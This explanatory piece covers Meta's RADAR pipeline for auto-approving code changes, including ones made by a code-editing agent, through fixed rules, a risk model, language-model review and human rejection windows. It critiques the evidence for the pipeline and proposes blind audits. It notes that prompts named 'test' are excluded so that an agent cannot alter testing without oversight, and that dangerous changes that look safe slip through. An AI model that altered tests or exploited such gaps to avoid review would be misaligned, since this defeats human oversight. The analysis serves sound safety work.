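1. Fixed rules exclude certain changes, including those to open-source code and to code covered by financial reporting rules. The tool that produced the change must also have Meta's approval.
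2. A statistical model estimates the risk that the change will cause a production incident, such as an outage. Depending on the source of the change, only the safest 20% or 50% continue.
3. A language model reads the code. It must classify every edit as a safe kind, such as removing unused code, and report a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. If it finds any sign of risk, a person reviews the change.

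Approved changes wait for a set period, during which a person can still reject them. For Meta's main code-editing agent, RADAR also checks the record of each preset prompt. A prompt qualifies only after 60 days with no incidents and few reverts or human rejections. RADAR excludes prompts with "test" in their names so that the agent can't change the testing system without human oversight. The default is stricter for changes written by people, of which only the safest 5% are eligible.

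RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720. The changes it reviewed had one third the revert rate and one fiftieth the production incident rate of other changes. Adams and colleagues note that these aren't causal estimates, because RADAR selects changes that were already less likely to cause trouble.

Selecting low-risk changes could by itself greatly lower the incident rate. Adams and colleagues give an example in which the risk model flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. If 100 out of 100,000 changes cause incidents, the 10,000 flagged changes would include 60 of them and the other 90,000 would include 40. The incident rate would be 13.5 times lower in the unflagged group, even if nobody reviewed anything. Meta's low incident rates are therefore good evidence that it can identify safe changes, but little evidence of how well the language model reviews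 them.

The paper also reports that RADAR reduced the median time to close a change by over 330%, which can't be true, since a reduction can't exceed 100%. The 35% reduction in median review time is easier to interpret, although it also compares changes RADAR selected with changes people reviewed.

Risk-based checking fails when a dangerous change looks safe. In the example above, 40% of the incidents came from changes that the risk model didn't flag. A score based on the diff might also have rated the permission change behind the Cloudflare outage as low risk. A staged rollout can limit the damage from some of these mistakes.

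Random audits by people who don't know RADAR's verdict would also help Meta estimate how many faults it misses among the changes it accepts. RADAR reviews up to 25,000 changes a day, so auditing 1% of them would mean up to 250 careful human reviews a day. Sending some eligible changes to human reviewers at random, and tracking both these and the remaining eligible changes after release, would give a fairer comparison between RADAR and human review than the current figures.
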